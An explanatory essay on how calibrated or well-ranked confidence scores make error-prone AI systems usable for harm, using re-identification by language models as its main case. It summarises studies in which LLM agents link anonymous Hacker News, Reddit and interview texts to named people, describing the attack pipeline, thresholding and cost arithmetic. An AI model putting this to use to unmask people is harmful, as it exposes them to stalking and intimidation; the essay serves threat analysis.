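# How well-calibrated confidence can make harmful AI capabilities usable

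## What are calibration and selective prediction?

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A system is well calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Selective prediction means using only the answers with high enough confidence. Engineers developed both for ordinary purposes, such as passing a doubtful diagnosis to a doctor. They also matter for misuse, because a person can do harm with a system that is wrong most of the time if they can tell which answers to act on.

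Suppose system B is built for re-identification, which means linking an anonymous account to a named person. An operator (the person or organisation that runs the system and acts on its output) gives it 1,000 anonymous accounts. It returns one name for each, and 300 of the names are right. An operator who acted on every name would act on 700 wrong ones. But each name comes with a confidence score, a number or label for how likely the name is to be right, and names with higher scores are right more often. Of the 100 names with the highest scores, 94 are right, compared with 206 of the other 900.

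So the operator sets a threshold, a minimum score that lets those 100 names through, and ignores everything below it. Precision, the share of the given answers that are right, rises from 30% to 94%. Coverage, the share of all cases on which the system gives an answer instead of abstaining, drops from 100% to 10%. System B itself hasn't changed, only its operating point, which is a threshold and the error rates that result from it. A system has as many operating points as it has distinct scores.

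In exchange, the operator loses the 206 right names below the threshold. Recall, the share of findable cases that the system correctly finds, measures this loss. If system B could in principle name all 1,000 account owners, recall falls from 30% to 9.4%. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a study of re-identification by language models, calculates recall this way. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) instead divides by the number of right answers the system produced, above or below the threshold, which would make recall 94 out of 300, or 31%. Recall figures from different papers are comparable only if their denominators are defined the same way.

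*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a perfect ordering, in which every right answer scores above every wrong one. For system B, that ordering would put all 300 right names first. Its precision would be 100% up to 30% coverage, and 0.30 divided by coverage after that. At 10% coverage, system B's actual precision is six percentage points below this maximum.

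### Precision depends on who is in the pool

The example has so far assumed that every account belongs to someone system B could name. Real pools are rarely like that. The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population searched, here the share of accounts with a findable owner. The false positive rate is the share of cases with nothing to find that the system flags anyway, here the share of the remaining accounts that get a name above the threshold. Together with recall, these two numbers fix precision:

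precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are flagged correctly, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all. Suppose the operator now searches 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 have a findable owner, so the base rate is 1%. Recall at the threshold is still 9.4%, and the false positive rate is 1%. System B gives 94 right names, plus 990 names for accounts with no findable owner. Precision is 94 ÷ (94 + 990), or 8.7%, whereas the same system at the same threshold had a precision of 94% before.

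The formula is exact for yes-or-no searches. Re-identification can also fail by naming the wrong person for an account whose real owner is in the pool, so Lermen and colleagues add the base rate times the rate of such mismatches to the denominator. The six wrong names in system B's original 100 are mismatches, and they lower precision in the large pool slightly further, to 94 ÷ 1,090, or 8.6%. To keep precision at 90% with the same 94 right names and six mismatches, the operator could allow only four false positives among 99,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues also point out that the base rate does not affect recall, the mismatch rate or the false positive rate, so a researcher can measure those three once and then calculate precision for any population.

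### Calibration and ranking ability

Calibration came into machine learning from statistics and weather forecasting. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur in the long run. The usual summary for AI systems is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated system. To compute it, one groups the answers by confidence score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

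Ranking ability is how well the scores put right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values. Two altered versions of system B show how much ranking ability and calibration can differ.

In one version, every name gets a score of 30%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 300 of the 1,000 names are right, but they are useless to the operator because any threshold accepts either all the names or none.

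In the other version, the top 100 names get a score of 99% and the remaining 900 get 70%. The actual shares of correct names are 94% and 23%, so the scores are too high throughout, and the expected calibration error is large, at 43 percentage points. Yet any threshold between 70% and 99% still selects the same 100 names, 94 of which are right. To learn how often this system's 99% scores are right, the operator only needs a few accounts whose owners are already known.

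That operator can also repair the scores by replacing every 99% with 94% and every 70% with 23%. This reduces the calibration error to zero but doesn't improve the selection. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Each threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one that admits the same answers, so precision and coverage stay the same. Rabanser and Papernot note that some standard methods can change the order. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can reorder answers slightly. Histogram binning gives all the scores in an interval one value, which loses some of the order by creating ties. In their image-recognition tests, temperature scaling cut the calibration error but left the distance to a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks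 reduced that distance most, because averaging does reorder the answers.

The usual measure of ranking ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to calibration measures because the paper studies confidence that models state in words, and such scores can be in the right order even when the numbers themselves are inaccurate. But AUROC can be misleading because it averages over the whole range of scores. The 99%-and-70% version of system B has a mediocre-looking AUROC of 0.65, but the operator discards nine tenths of that range.

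The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) warns that it mixes the two properties. The constant 30% version of system B gets 0.21 and the overconfident version gets 0.36. Lower is better, so the constant version rates higher even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling lowers the overconfident version's Brier score to 0.16. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart split the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which reflects how well a forecaster sorts cases into groups. They argue that calibration alone doesn't test expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration part arbitrarily small.

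Real systems show the same split. Alves and Vermeersch had a small open language model answer 10,705 questions, and it got 81% right. They compared several ways of scoring its answers, and for each one found the largest share of answers an operator could accept while keeping 95% of the accepted answers right.

| Where the score comes from | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
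|---|---|---|---|
| A small classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| The average log-probability of the words in the answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| A separate model built for yes-or-no decisions | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| The same model, in a second call, as judge of the answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| A score the model writes next to its answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

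The worst-calibrated score is by far the most useful for selection, while the scores tied for best calibration are nearly useless. Rescaling then cut the classifier's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing its ranking. Alves and Vermeersch used a single small model, and about 98% of the questions came from one reading-comprehension dataset, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. However, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), on conflicts between dated facts in language models, reports a similar pattern, with detectors that have calibration errors below 0.02 but AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66, in some cases no better than chance.

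### From Chow's reject option to a threshold on any score

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer predates most of machine learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters blurred by wear or noise, and looked for the design that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Under Chow's rule, the machine answers when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold that depends on the costs of errors and rejections. The machine does not need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, as long as it is known to be above 80%.

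El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, took up the name "selective classification" for this and put the trade-off between coverage and error at the centre of the theory. By then researchers had already given some neural networks a reject option, and work on deep networks, which have many layers, followed later. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a finished network and any score that ranks its answers, and they say outright that the score need not be a true probability. Their procedure takes a sample of cases with known answers and sorts it by score. It then tries a threshold, counts the errors above it, and computes how high the true error rate could plausibly be given that count. If this bound is under the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold to gain coverage, and if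 not, a higher one. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, it held the error rate to 2% at almost 60% coverage, with a 99.9% guarantee. (An answer counted as right there if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.)

Such a guarantee requires many known answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold for one of their smaller tests. The sample also has to resemble the cases the system will handle later. An operator trying to identify the owners of anonymous accounts may have few known answers, or only answers about people who never hid very carefully. Good ranking then gives the operator a sorted list with no indication of where to stop. If the scores are calibrated, accepting only answers scored at 90% or higher should give a precision of at least 90%, without the operator having to check any of them.

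But confidence has to be calibrated for the population it is used on, and calibration often doesn't transfer to a new one. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier to six unfamiliar question sets, it still ranked answers better than every competing method, but the threshold that had given 95% accuracy on the original questions now gave 88%.

Calibration and precision can conflict. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that abstains to keep its confidence scores calibrated. If it gives 70% confidence to two groups of answers, one right 99% of the time and the other 70% of the time, it should drop the more accurate group. That may suit a doctor who needs to know a patient's true risk, but an operator who wants correct names would drop the less accurate group instead.

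### The claim, and a loose word

The claim is that an AI system that is often wrong becomes usable for harm once its operator can tell from its confidence scores which answers are right. This depends mostly on the system's ranking ability, meaning how reliably it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration matters when the operator has to choose a confidence threshold and has little to check it against.

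Much of the literature uses the word "calibration" for both. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) open *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* with two models that are each right 90% of the time, and credit calibration for the better one's ability to flag its errors. But a model that was right 90% of the time and gave every answer 90% confidence would also be perfectly calibrated, and it would flag nothing. They make the same point a page later with a model that always gives 70%. Rabanser and Papernot argue at length that calibration and ranking differ, but still write "ranking (calibration) error" in their conclusion. The stage that Lermen and colleagues call "Calibrate" collects confidence scores, or sorts the proposed matches from most to least plausible, and then sets a cut-off. This is ranking followed by the choice of an operating point, and it would work just as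 well if none of the scores equalled the actual probability that a match was correct.

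## When is a confidence score worth anything to an operator?

A confidence score has value if it changes what the operator does, and that depends on what right and wrong actions bring. Suppose acting on a right answer gains the operator B, acting on a wrong one loses C, and doing nothing brings zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it brings pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive when

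p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a wrong action loses nine times what a right one gains, the threshold is 90%. If it loses a tenth of that gain, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the operator can measure both in money, hours or any other unit.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule and notes that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational. For example, a bank may refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat without a firm diagnosis. A review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reports a calculated threshold of only about 2–3% for tuberculosis, because leaving the disease untreated does far more harm than treating a healthy person. *Why Language Models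 Hallucinate* (2025) proposes using the rule to score tests of language models. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would earn one.

The re-identification system from the earlier example got 300 of 1,000 names right, including 94 of its top 100. With B at 1,000 and a wrong action costing 9,000, acting on every name loses 6 million, while acting on the top 100 gains 40,000. If a wrong action costs only 100, acting on every name gains 230,000, while acting on the top 100 gains 93,400. About 23% of the other 900 names are right, which is well above the 9% threshold, so filtering them out reduces the operator's gain.

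Confidence therefore makes this system usable only if the operator's threshold is between 30% and 94%, which means a wrong action loses between 0.43 and 15.7 times what a right one gains. With a lower threshold, the operator could profit from acting on the names without sorting them, and with a higher one, even the names with the highest confidence are too risky.

The same scores can be valuable to one operator and worthless to another. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) constructs two perfectly calibrated systems for spotting a type of immature blood cell. They tie on a standard measure of how well scores separate cases, but one is better for a user who acts once the score reaches 25%, and the other for a user who waits for 50%.

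### Checking before acting

Many operators can check an answer before acting on it. Suppose a check costs v and always shows whether the answer is right. The operator gains B from each right answer and discards the wrong ones, so checking is worthwhile when pB > v, where p is the probability that the answer is right. If B is 1,000 and v is 400, an answer is worth checking when it is more than 40% likely to be right.

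Checking all 1,000 names costs 400,000 and finds 300 hits worth 300,000, a loss of 100,000. Checking only the top 100 costs 40,000 and finds 94 hits worth 94,000, a gain of 54,000. Confidence makes an unusable capability usable when v ÷ B, the cost of a check divided by the value of a hit, is higher than the precision of the unsorted answers but lower than the precision of the filtered ones. In this example, that is true of any check that costs between 300 and 940.

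| Cost of one check | Result of checking all 1,000 names | Result of checking only the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +299,000 | +93,900 |
| 250 | +50,000 | +69,000 |
| 400 | −100,000 | +54,000 |
| 1,000 | −700,000 | −6,000 |

When checks take very little time or money, as in the first row, the operator should check everything, and confidence adds little. Software can come close to this, because a program either works or doesn't. The internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that models that look for security flaws generally hedge most findings with words like "possibly", and people waste time dismissing those findings. Mythos Preview can write code to trigger a suspected flaw, run it, and revise its hypothesis if nothing happens. If the code does trigger the flaw,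 the operator has little need for a confidence score.

Even in software, some checks still need people. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%, but human review still limited the pace. The firms also rate each flaw's severity and write a report for the people who maintain the software. An attacker looking for one working flaw could skip most of this work.

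Ranking names by confidence is also useful when each check takes little effort but the operator has too few staff to check every name. An operator with time for only 100 checks finds about 30 correct names by picking at random and 94 by checking the highest-confidence names first.

An operator who can check may still prefer not to. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, works out the full rule for readers who can ignore a scientific paper, verify it or trust it. In the notation used here, the operator should

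- ignore answers with a probability below v ÷ B,
- check those between v ÷ B and 1 − v ÷ C,
- act without checking on anything above that.

With B at 1,000, v at 400 and C at 9,000, the upper limit is 95.6%, so the operator checks the names scored at 94%. If C falls to 5,000, the limit drops to 92% and the operator acts on those names without checking them. If C falls to 100, a check that costs 400 is never worth it, and the operator goes back to the simple threshold of C ÷ (B + C), about 9%.

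Kuhle mainly studies what happens when papers become easier to write but not to verify. Readers' attention gets scarcer, which makes each check harder to justify, and the range of papers worth verifying shrinks from both ends until readers verify almost none. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that firms will similarly use AI output unverified as automation gets cheaper faster than verification does. Both are theoretical models, but the same logic applies to an operator whose system produces more names than the staff can check. A growing share of the names the operator acts on will be unchecked.

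### What calibration adds to ranking

These rules all require p, the actual probability that an answer is right, which a ranking alone does not provide. For models that rank cases correctly but give poor probabilities, Elkan advises finding the cut-off by experiment, which requires cases with known answers.

With calibrated scores, the operator can use the threshold from the formula directly. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate this with a rain forecast. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet is a loss of 0.9, one should carry it whenever a calibrated forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain. Someone planning a garden party can use the same forecast with a different threshold. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that with calibrated forecasts, no threshold does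 better than the one based on the user's own gains and losses, as long as these are the same in every case. They may differ between targets, and an operator who cares most about a few targets needs scores that are calibrated for those. Gopalan and Hu note that a system can be calibrated overall but badly calibrated for a small group.

Trusting a miscalibrated threshold can lead to large losses. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) trained language models to take a target from the user's prompt and answer only when they are at least that likely to be right. An earlier attempt had failed because the training method largely cancelled out the differences in penalty between targets. With that fixed, raising the target from 10% to 90% made a small model abstain on about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it did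 answer rose from about 68% to 81%. The model therefore responded to the target, but its accuracy fell well short of 90%. An operator who loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should at least break even at 90% accuracy. At 81%, they would lose an average of 0.9 times the gain from a right answer on each question the model answers.

An operator can also add up calibrated scores to forecast how many answers will be right before checking any. In the overconfident version of the example system, scores of 99% for the top 100 names and 70% for the rest add up to 729 right names, but only 300 are right. At 400 per check, the operator would expect to gain 329,000 by checking every name, but would lose 100,000. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) treats calibration as essential for estimating a model's accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of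 Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses confidence scores to estimate accuracy on medical images without true labels. It argues that existing methods struggle when some classes are rare, and corrects confidence separately for each class. Operators searching for a few people in a large population would face the same difficulty.

#### Combining evidence and correcting for the base rate

Two rankings do not show how much weight each deserves. Calibrated evidence does, and the easiest way to combine it is with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

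new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance, or odds of 1 to 999, that two accounts belong to the same person. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 raises the probability to about 3%, and a second, independent piece with a ratio of 20 raises it to about 38%. Neither piece alone would interest an operator, but together they bring the probability close to the 40% at which a check is worthwhile.

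Pieces of real evidence often overlap, and multiplying their likelihood ratios then overstates their combined strength. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to weight and calibrate overlapping scores together. Seven systems compared pairs of blog posts from 2,287 authors. Five counted features such as pairs of adjacent characters or function words, and two used representations from language models. Combining systems strengthened evidence that pointed the right way and weakened evidence that pointed the wrong way, and the results stayed well calibrated.

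The same arithmetic corrects a score for a new base rate. Suppose a system gives an answer a score of 90%, and its scores are calibrated for a population in which half the cases are positive. The evidence moved the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. In a population where only 1% of cases are positive, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. If a check costs 400 and a hit earns 1,000, an operator who trusted the 90% and checked such answers would lose about 317 on each, on average. To be 90% sure in the new population, the operator would need answers that scored 99.9% in the old one.

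Elkan proves the general version of this correction and states its main assumption, that only the base rate has changed. Positive and negative cases must each produce the same range of scores as before. This assumption fails if, for example, people in the new population hide their identities more carefully. The operator also has to know the new base rate, at least roughly.

The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it matters only for deciding where to stop. To decide that with only a ranking, an operator would need new cases with known answers. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 cases contains only about ten positives.

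### Who bears the cost of errors

The C in the formula is the operator's own loss, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose a right name is again worth 1,000 to the operator, and that when the operator acts on a wrong one, the operator loses 100 and the wrongly named person loses 8,900. An operator who ignores that person's loss uses a threshold of 9%. An operator who had to bear it as well would lose 9,000 in total and use a threshold of 90%.

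With the example system, the first operator acts on all 1,000 names and gains 230,000, while 700 wrongly named people lose 6.23 million between them. The second acts on 100 names, and six people are wrongly named. (Neither calculation counts the harm to people the system names correctly. If the operator is a stalker, they are the intended victims.)

If this is right, police forces, militaries and fraudsters would set high thresholds and check doubtful answers when they suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, but set low thresholds and skip checks when others do, even if they could easily get better precision. Laws, reputation or conscience can make operators bear some of the consequences. An operator who bears almost none of them and still insists on high precision would be evidence against this prediction.

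Decision-makers adjust their thresholds to the stakes. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians decided whether to treat hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For hospital patients whose possible tuberculosis was outside the brain, the estimated treatment threshold was about 80% if the patient was stable and 3% if not.

It is less clear how much the decision-maker's own share of the cost matters. In surveys, most doctors say they would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20–50%, far above the calculated threshold of 2–3%. One explanation in the review is that doctors mind causing a death through unnecessary treatment more than allowing one by not treating. Including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in a study in Rwanda, but lowered it from 2.9% to 2.0% in a study covering India, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

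Bug reports are a closer parallel, because the sender loses little if a report is wrong, while the software's maintainers have to read it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports in February 2026 after a flood of AI-generated junk. By April the junk had gone, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a blog post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. About 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, and more of the rest than before identified some other real bug. In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better tools. That suggests the errors fell because accuracy improved, not because reporters had begun to face consequences for their mistakes. The maintainers' workload still grew, as reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate.

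### Operators who do not need precision

Some harmful actors don't care whether they are right. A group that wants to frighten its critics may benefit from threatening the wrong people too. In the formula, C is then zero or negative, and the threshold falls to zero or below. Elkan shows that if acting on a negative case is no worse than leaving it alone, the best policy is to act on every case. Confidence scores are useless to such an operator, and even an inaccurate system is good enough.

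So the thesis applies only to misuse where the operator loses something by making mistakes or checking for them. Making a system's confidence less informative would do nothing against an operator who loses nothing by either. But intimidation often needs some precision. To silence critics, a group must convince them that speaking out makes them more likely to be targeted. Random threats give critics no reason to stop, since silence wouldn't protect them. The group can tolerate many errors, but it must target critics more often than other people.

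An operator who relies on volume wants hits but can tolerate many misses. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. Recipients bear most of the cost. Sending one more message costs the sender almost nothing, so even a tiny chance of a sale justifies it, which fits the cost rule with a threshold close to zero. The threshold rises if each reply leads to hours of work for the sender, as in Herley's model of email scammers.

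## How did confidence filtering make re-identification by language models usable?

Of all misuses, researchers have measured the effect of confidence most directly for re-identification, which predates language models. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of film ratings was enough to link people in an anonymous Netflix dataset to their public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method worked on tables of films, scores and dates. Identifying who wrote a few hundred forum comments still required someone to read the comments, infer details about the writer and look for a match by hand.

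Language models can re-identify people from what they post online. In the simplest test by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent with web search tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from descriptions of their posts. The researchers knew who the users were because each had linked to a LinkedIn profile. A language model first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the descriptions. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90%, and abstained on nearly all the others. It cost $1–4 per person.

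An agent that either answers or abstains, however, gives only one combination of precision and recall. Lermen and colleagues built a second attack that scores every match it proposes, to see how far an operator could raise precision and how much recall would fall as a result.

### The attack and its test data

The second attack has four stages:

1. Extract: a language model condenses a person's posts into a list of identifying details, such as their city, profession, hobbies and opinions.
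2. Search: the attack turns each description into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the candidates with the closest embeddings.
3. Reason: a language model reads the closest candidates' descriptions and picks the most plausible match.
4. Calibrate: each match gets a confidence score, and the attack discards those below a threshold.

Nobody can check the matches if the targets are truly anonymous, so the researchers made test data in which they knew the right matches. The first dataset has 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them on Hacker News. A language model removed the direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, and the attack then had to find each person's account among about 89,000.

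For the other two datasets, the researchers split each Reddit user's activity into two profiles and tested whether the attack could match them. One dataset covers 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The attack could use only which films a person mentioned in each profile, when they mentioned them, and how much they seemed to like them. Almost half of these people had mentioned just one film in both profiles. The other dataset splits people's comments by date and leaves out a year in the middle, so that the two profiles don't discuss the same news. In its main test, the attack searched 10,000 candidates for the later profiles of 5,000 people.

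### What better scores added

| Test | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Search and high-effort reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit, split by date | Adapted Netflix method | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Reddit, split by date | Search only | 38.3% | 16.0% |
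| Reddit, split by date | Search and choice from a shortlist | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Reddit, split by date | The same choices, ranked in pairs | 67.3% | 38.4% |

On Hacker News, reasoning doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99%. At 99% precision, an operator could find one of the 987 people with the old method, about 43 with search alone, and about 445 with reasoning, with four wrong matches among them. More reasoning effort also helped mainly among the most confident matches. Low and high effort found about the same number of people at 90% precision, but at 99% low effort found only 36.0%.

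A few confident mistakes can change the figures at 99% precision a lot. In a separate experiment on the effect of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% instead of 45.1% for the same number of candidates. At 90% precision, the results of the two experiments are within a percentage point of each other.

The Hacker News result does not show how much of the gain came from confidence. The reasoning stage both picks better matches and scores them better, and either improvement would raise recall at a fixed precision. The Reddit test split by date separates the two effects. In the attack's last step, a language model compares two proposed matches at a time and decides which is more plausible. The attack pairs proposed matches that have similar results so far, as in a chess tournament, and turns the outcomes into a ranking.

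This step reorders the proposed matches without changing them, and it raises recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. The operator can therefore act on about 1,900 correct matches instead of about 1,000. This is the study's clearest evidence that better ranking alone makes an attack more usable.

The film test shows how a weak attack can still be useful. At 99% precision it found only 2.8% of the 9,781 people, but that is still about 270 people, and only about three matches would be wrong. At 90% precision it found 8.5% of people overall and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both profiles.

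### Why similarity was a poor confidence score

The search stage already scores each match by the similarity between the two embeddings, and this score was good for narrowing down the candidates. In the Reddit test split by date, the right person was the closest candidate about 60% of the time and among the closest 15 about 80% of the time.

Similarity was much worse at showing whether the attack had found anyone. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 people who had no second profile in the pool, then sorted all 10,000 people by how similar their closest candidate was. People near the top of the list were hardly more likely to have a match than people chosen at random.

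A likely reason is that similarity depends too little on how unusual the shared details are. Two profiles that each describe a married software engineer in London who follows football can be almost identical and belong to different people. Two profiles that mention the same small town, rare pet and obscure instrument probably belong to the same person, even if little else in them overlaps. The likelihood ratio is much higher in the second case. A language model that reads both profiles can take the rarity of the shared details into account.

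The researchers tried two ways of getting better scores from language models. For Hacker News and the film test, the model that checked each match also output its confidence in the match. For the Reddit test split by date, they used the tournament. On the film data, the tournament reached 0.7% recall at 99% precision, compared with 3.1% for stated confidence. However, the tournament used a much weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better in general.

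A tournament needs many proposed matches to compare, so a stalker looking for one person could not use it. The stalker could use the model's stated confidence, but would have to find out how often matches at a given confidence are correct.

### When most people have no match

In all the results above, everyone the attack looked for had a match in the pool. When some people have none, precision follows from the earlier formula, to which Lermen and colleagues add the mismatch rate (the share of people with a match for whom the attack picks someone else):

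precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + base rate × mismatch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose recall is 0.5, the mismatch rate is 0.02 and the false positive rate is 0.01. For 10,000 people, the attack then gives these results:

| People with a match | Right matches | Mismatches | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
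| 10% | 500 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% | 50 | 2 | 99 | 33% |

If only one person in 10,000 has a match, precision falls to about 0.5%. An operator can raise the threshold, which lowers recall but, if the scores are good, lowers the false positive rate much faster. Lermen and colleagues tested this by running the attack on 5,000 people with a match and 5,000 without, then calculating recall at 90% precision for different base rates. Recall was still about 9% when only one person in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that the attack can probably still find some of the few identifiable people.

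This figure is based on very little data. Among a million people, 100 would have a match, and the attack would find nine of them. For 90% precision, it could produce only one false positive in the million. But the researchers had only 5,000 people without a match, and a single false positive among them would correspond to about 200 in a million. The 9% therefore depends on a threshold at which they saw no false positives.

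Zero false positives out of 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 5,000, or 600 in a million. At that upper limit, the nine right matches would come with about 600 wrong ones, and precision would be about 1.5%. The measured rate of zero also explains why recall levels off at 9% rather than falling further as matches get rarer, because the base rate then cancels out of the formula. The calculation also leaves out the tournament, because a match's rank there depends on which other matches take part.

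Nobody has run the attack on pools of a million or more candidates, so results at that scale are extrapolations. On Hacker News, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, dropping by roughly the same amount each time the pool grew tenfold. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. For the Reddit test split by date, a line through the results for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates gives about 35% at a million. Lermen and colleagues call this a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error.

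### Confidence in words

Many operators would use a simpler system than this, an off-the-shelf model that searches the web and reports its confidence. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how reliable such reports are. They started with 822 people who had taken public questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write a fictional interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers then removed direct identifiers, including all personal names.

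Fifteen configurations (combinations of a model, a level of reasoning effort and access to search) tried to name the interviewees. The five most accurate listed the right person for 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. Each suggested name came with a confidence label. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18.2–44.6% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89.4–96.7% of those labelled "High" or "Very High".

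Part of this increase comes from how Wen and Li count, because a model could suggest several people for one interview and at most one could be right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash suggested 2,087 names for 822 interviews, so its unfiltered precision couldn't have exceeded 39% even if every list had contained the right person. The labels picked out the best name within a list and also showed which interviews had a reliable answer at all, which an operator needs to know to decide whom to leave alone.

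Filtering kept between 16.7% and 91.7% of correct identifications, depending on the configuration. This range appears to include weaker configurations and ones without search. Kimi K3, one of the five most accurate, gave a high confidence label in 39.4% of interviews, and few of those names were wrong. The published figures imply that filtering kept roughly three quarters of its correct identifications.

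Wen and Li conclude that overall accuracy "understates the threat" because the filter keeps most of a model's correct identifications and makes each claim two to five times as reliable. This is fair for the best configurations. Their overall accuracy of about 48% does not show that an operator could pick out a large group of names of which more than nine in ten are right, though it slightly overstates how many people the operator could identify. Wen and Li's description does not fit a configuration that keeps only 16.7% of its correct answers.

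These results show that the models can rank their answers by how likely they are to be correct. Wen and Li call this calibration, but "High" is not a probability. To use the labels, an operator has to learn from known cases how often answers with each label are correct for a particular model.

#### The same label means different things

The meanings of these confidence labels vary widely between models. For the six strongest configurations, precision differed by 7–22 percentage points between "High" and "Very High", so an operator could accept both. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, 97% of the "Very High" names were right, compared with 44% of the "High" ones. An operator who carried over the rule "accept High or better" from another model to Gemini 3.1 Pro would get many wrong names.

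Precision also depended on whom the models were looking for. Across all configurations, 90% of the high-confidence names were right when the interviewee was a professor, but only 48% were right for actors. Professors have public records of their institutions, subjects and publications that fit one person, while actors share their credits with the rest of the cast. A threshold set using professors would be far too low for actors.

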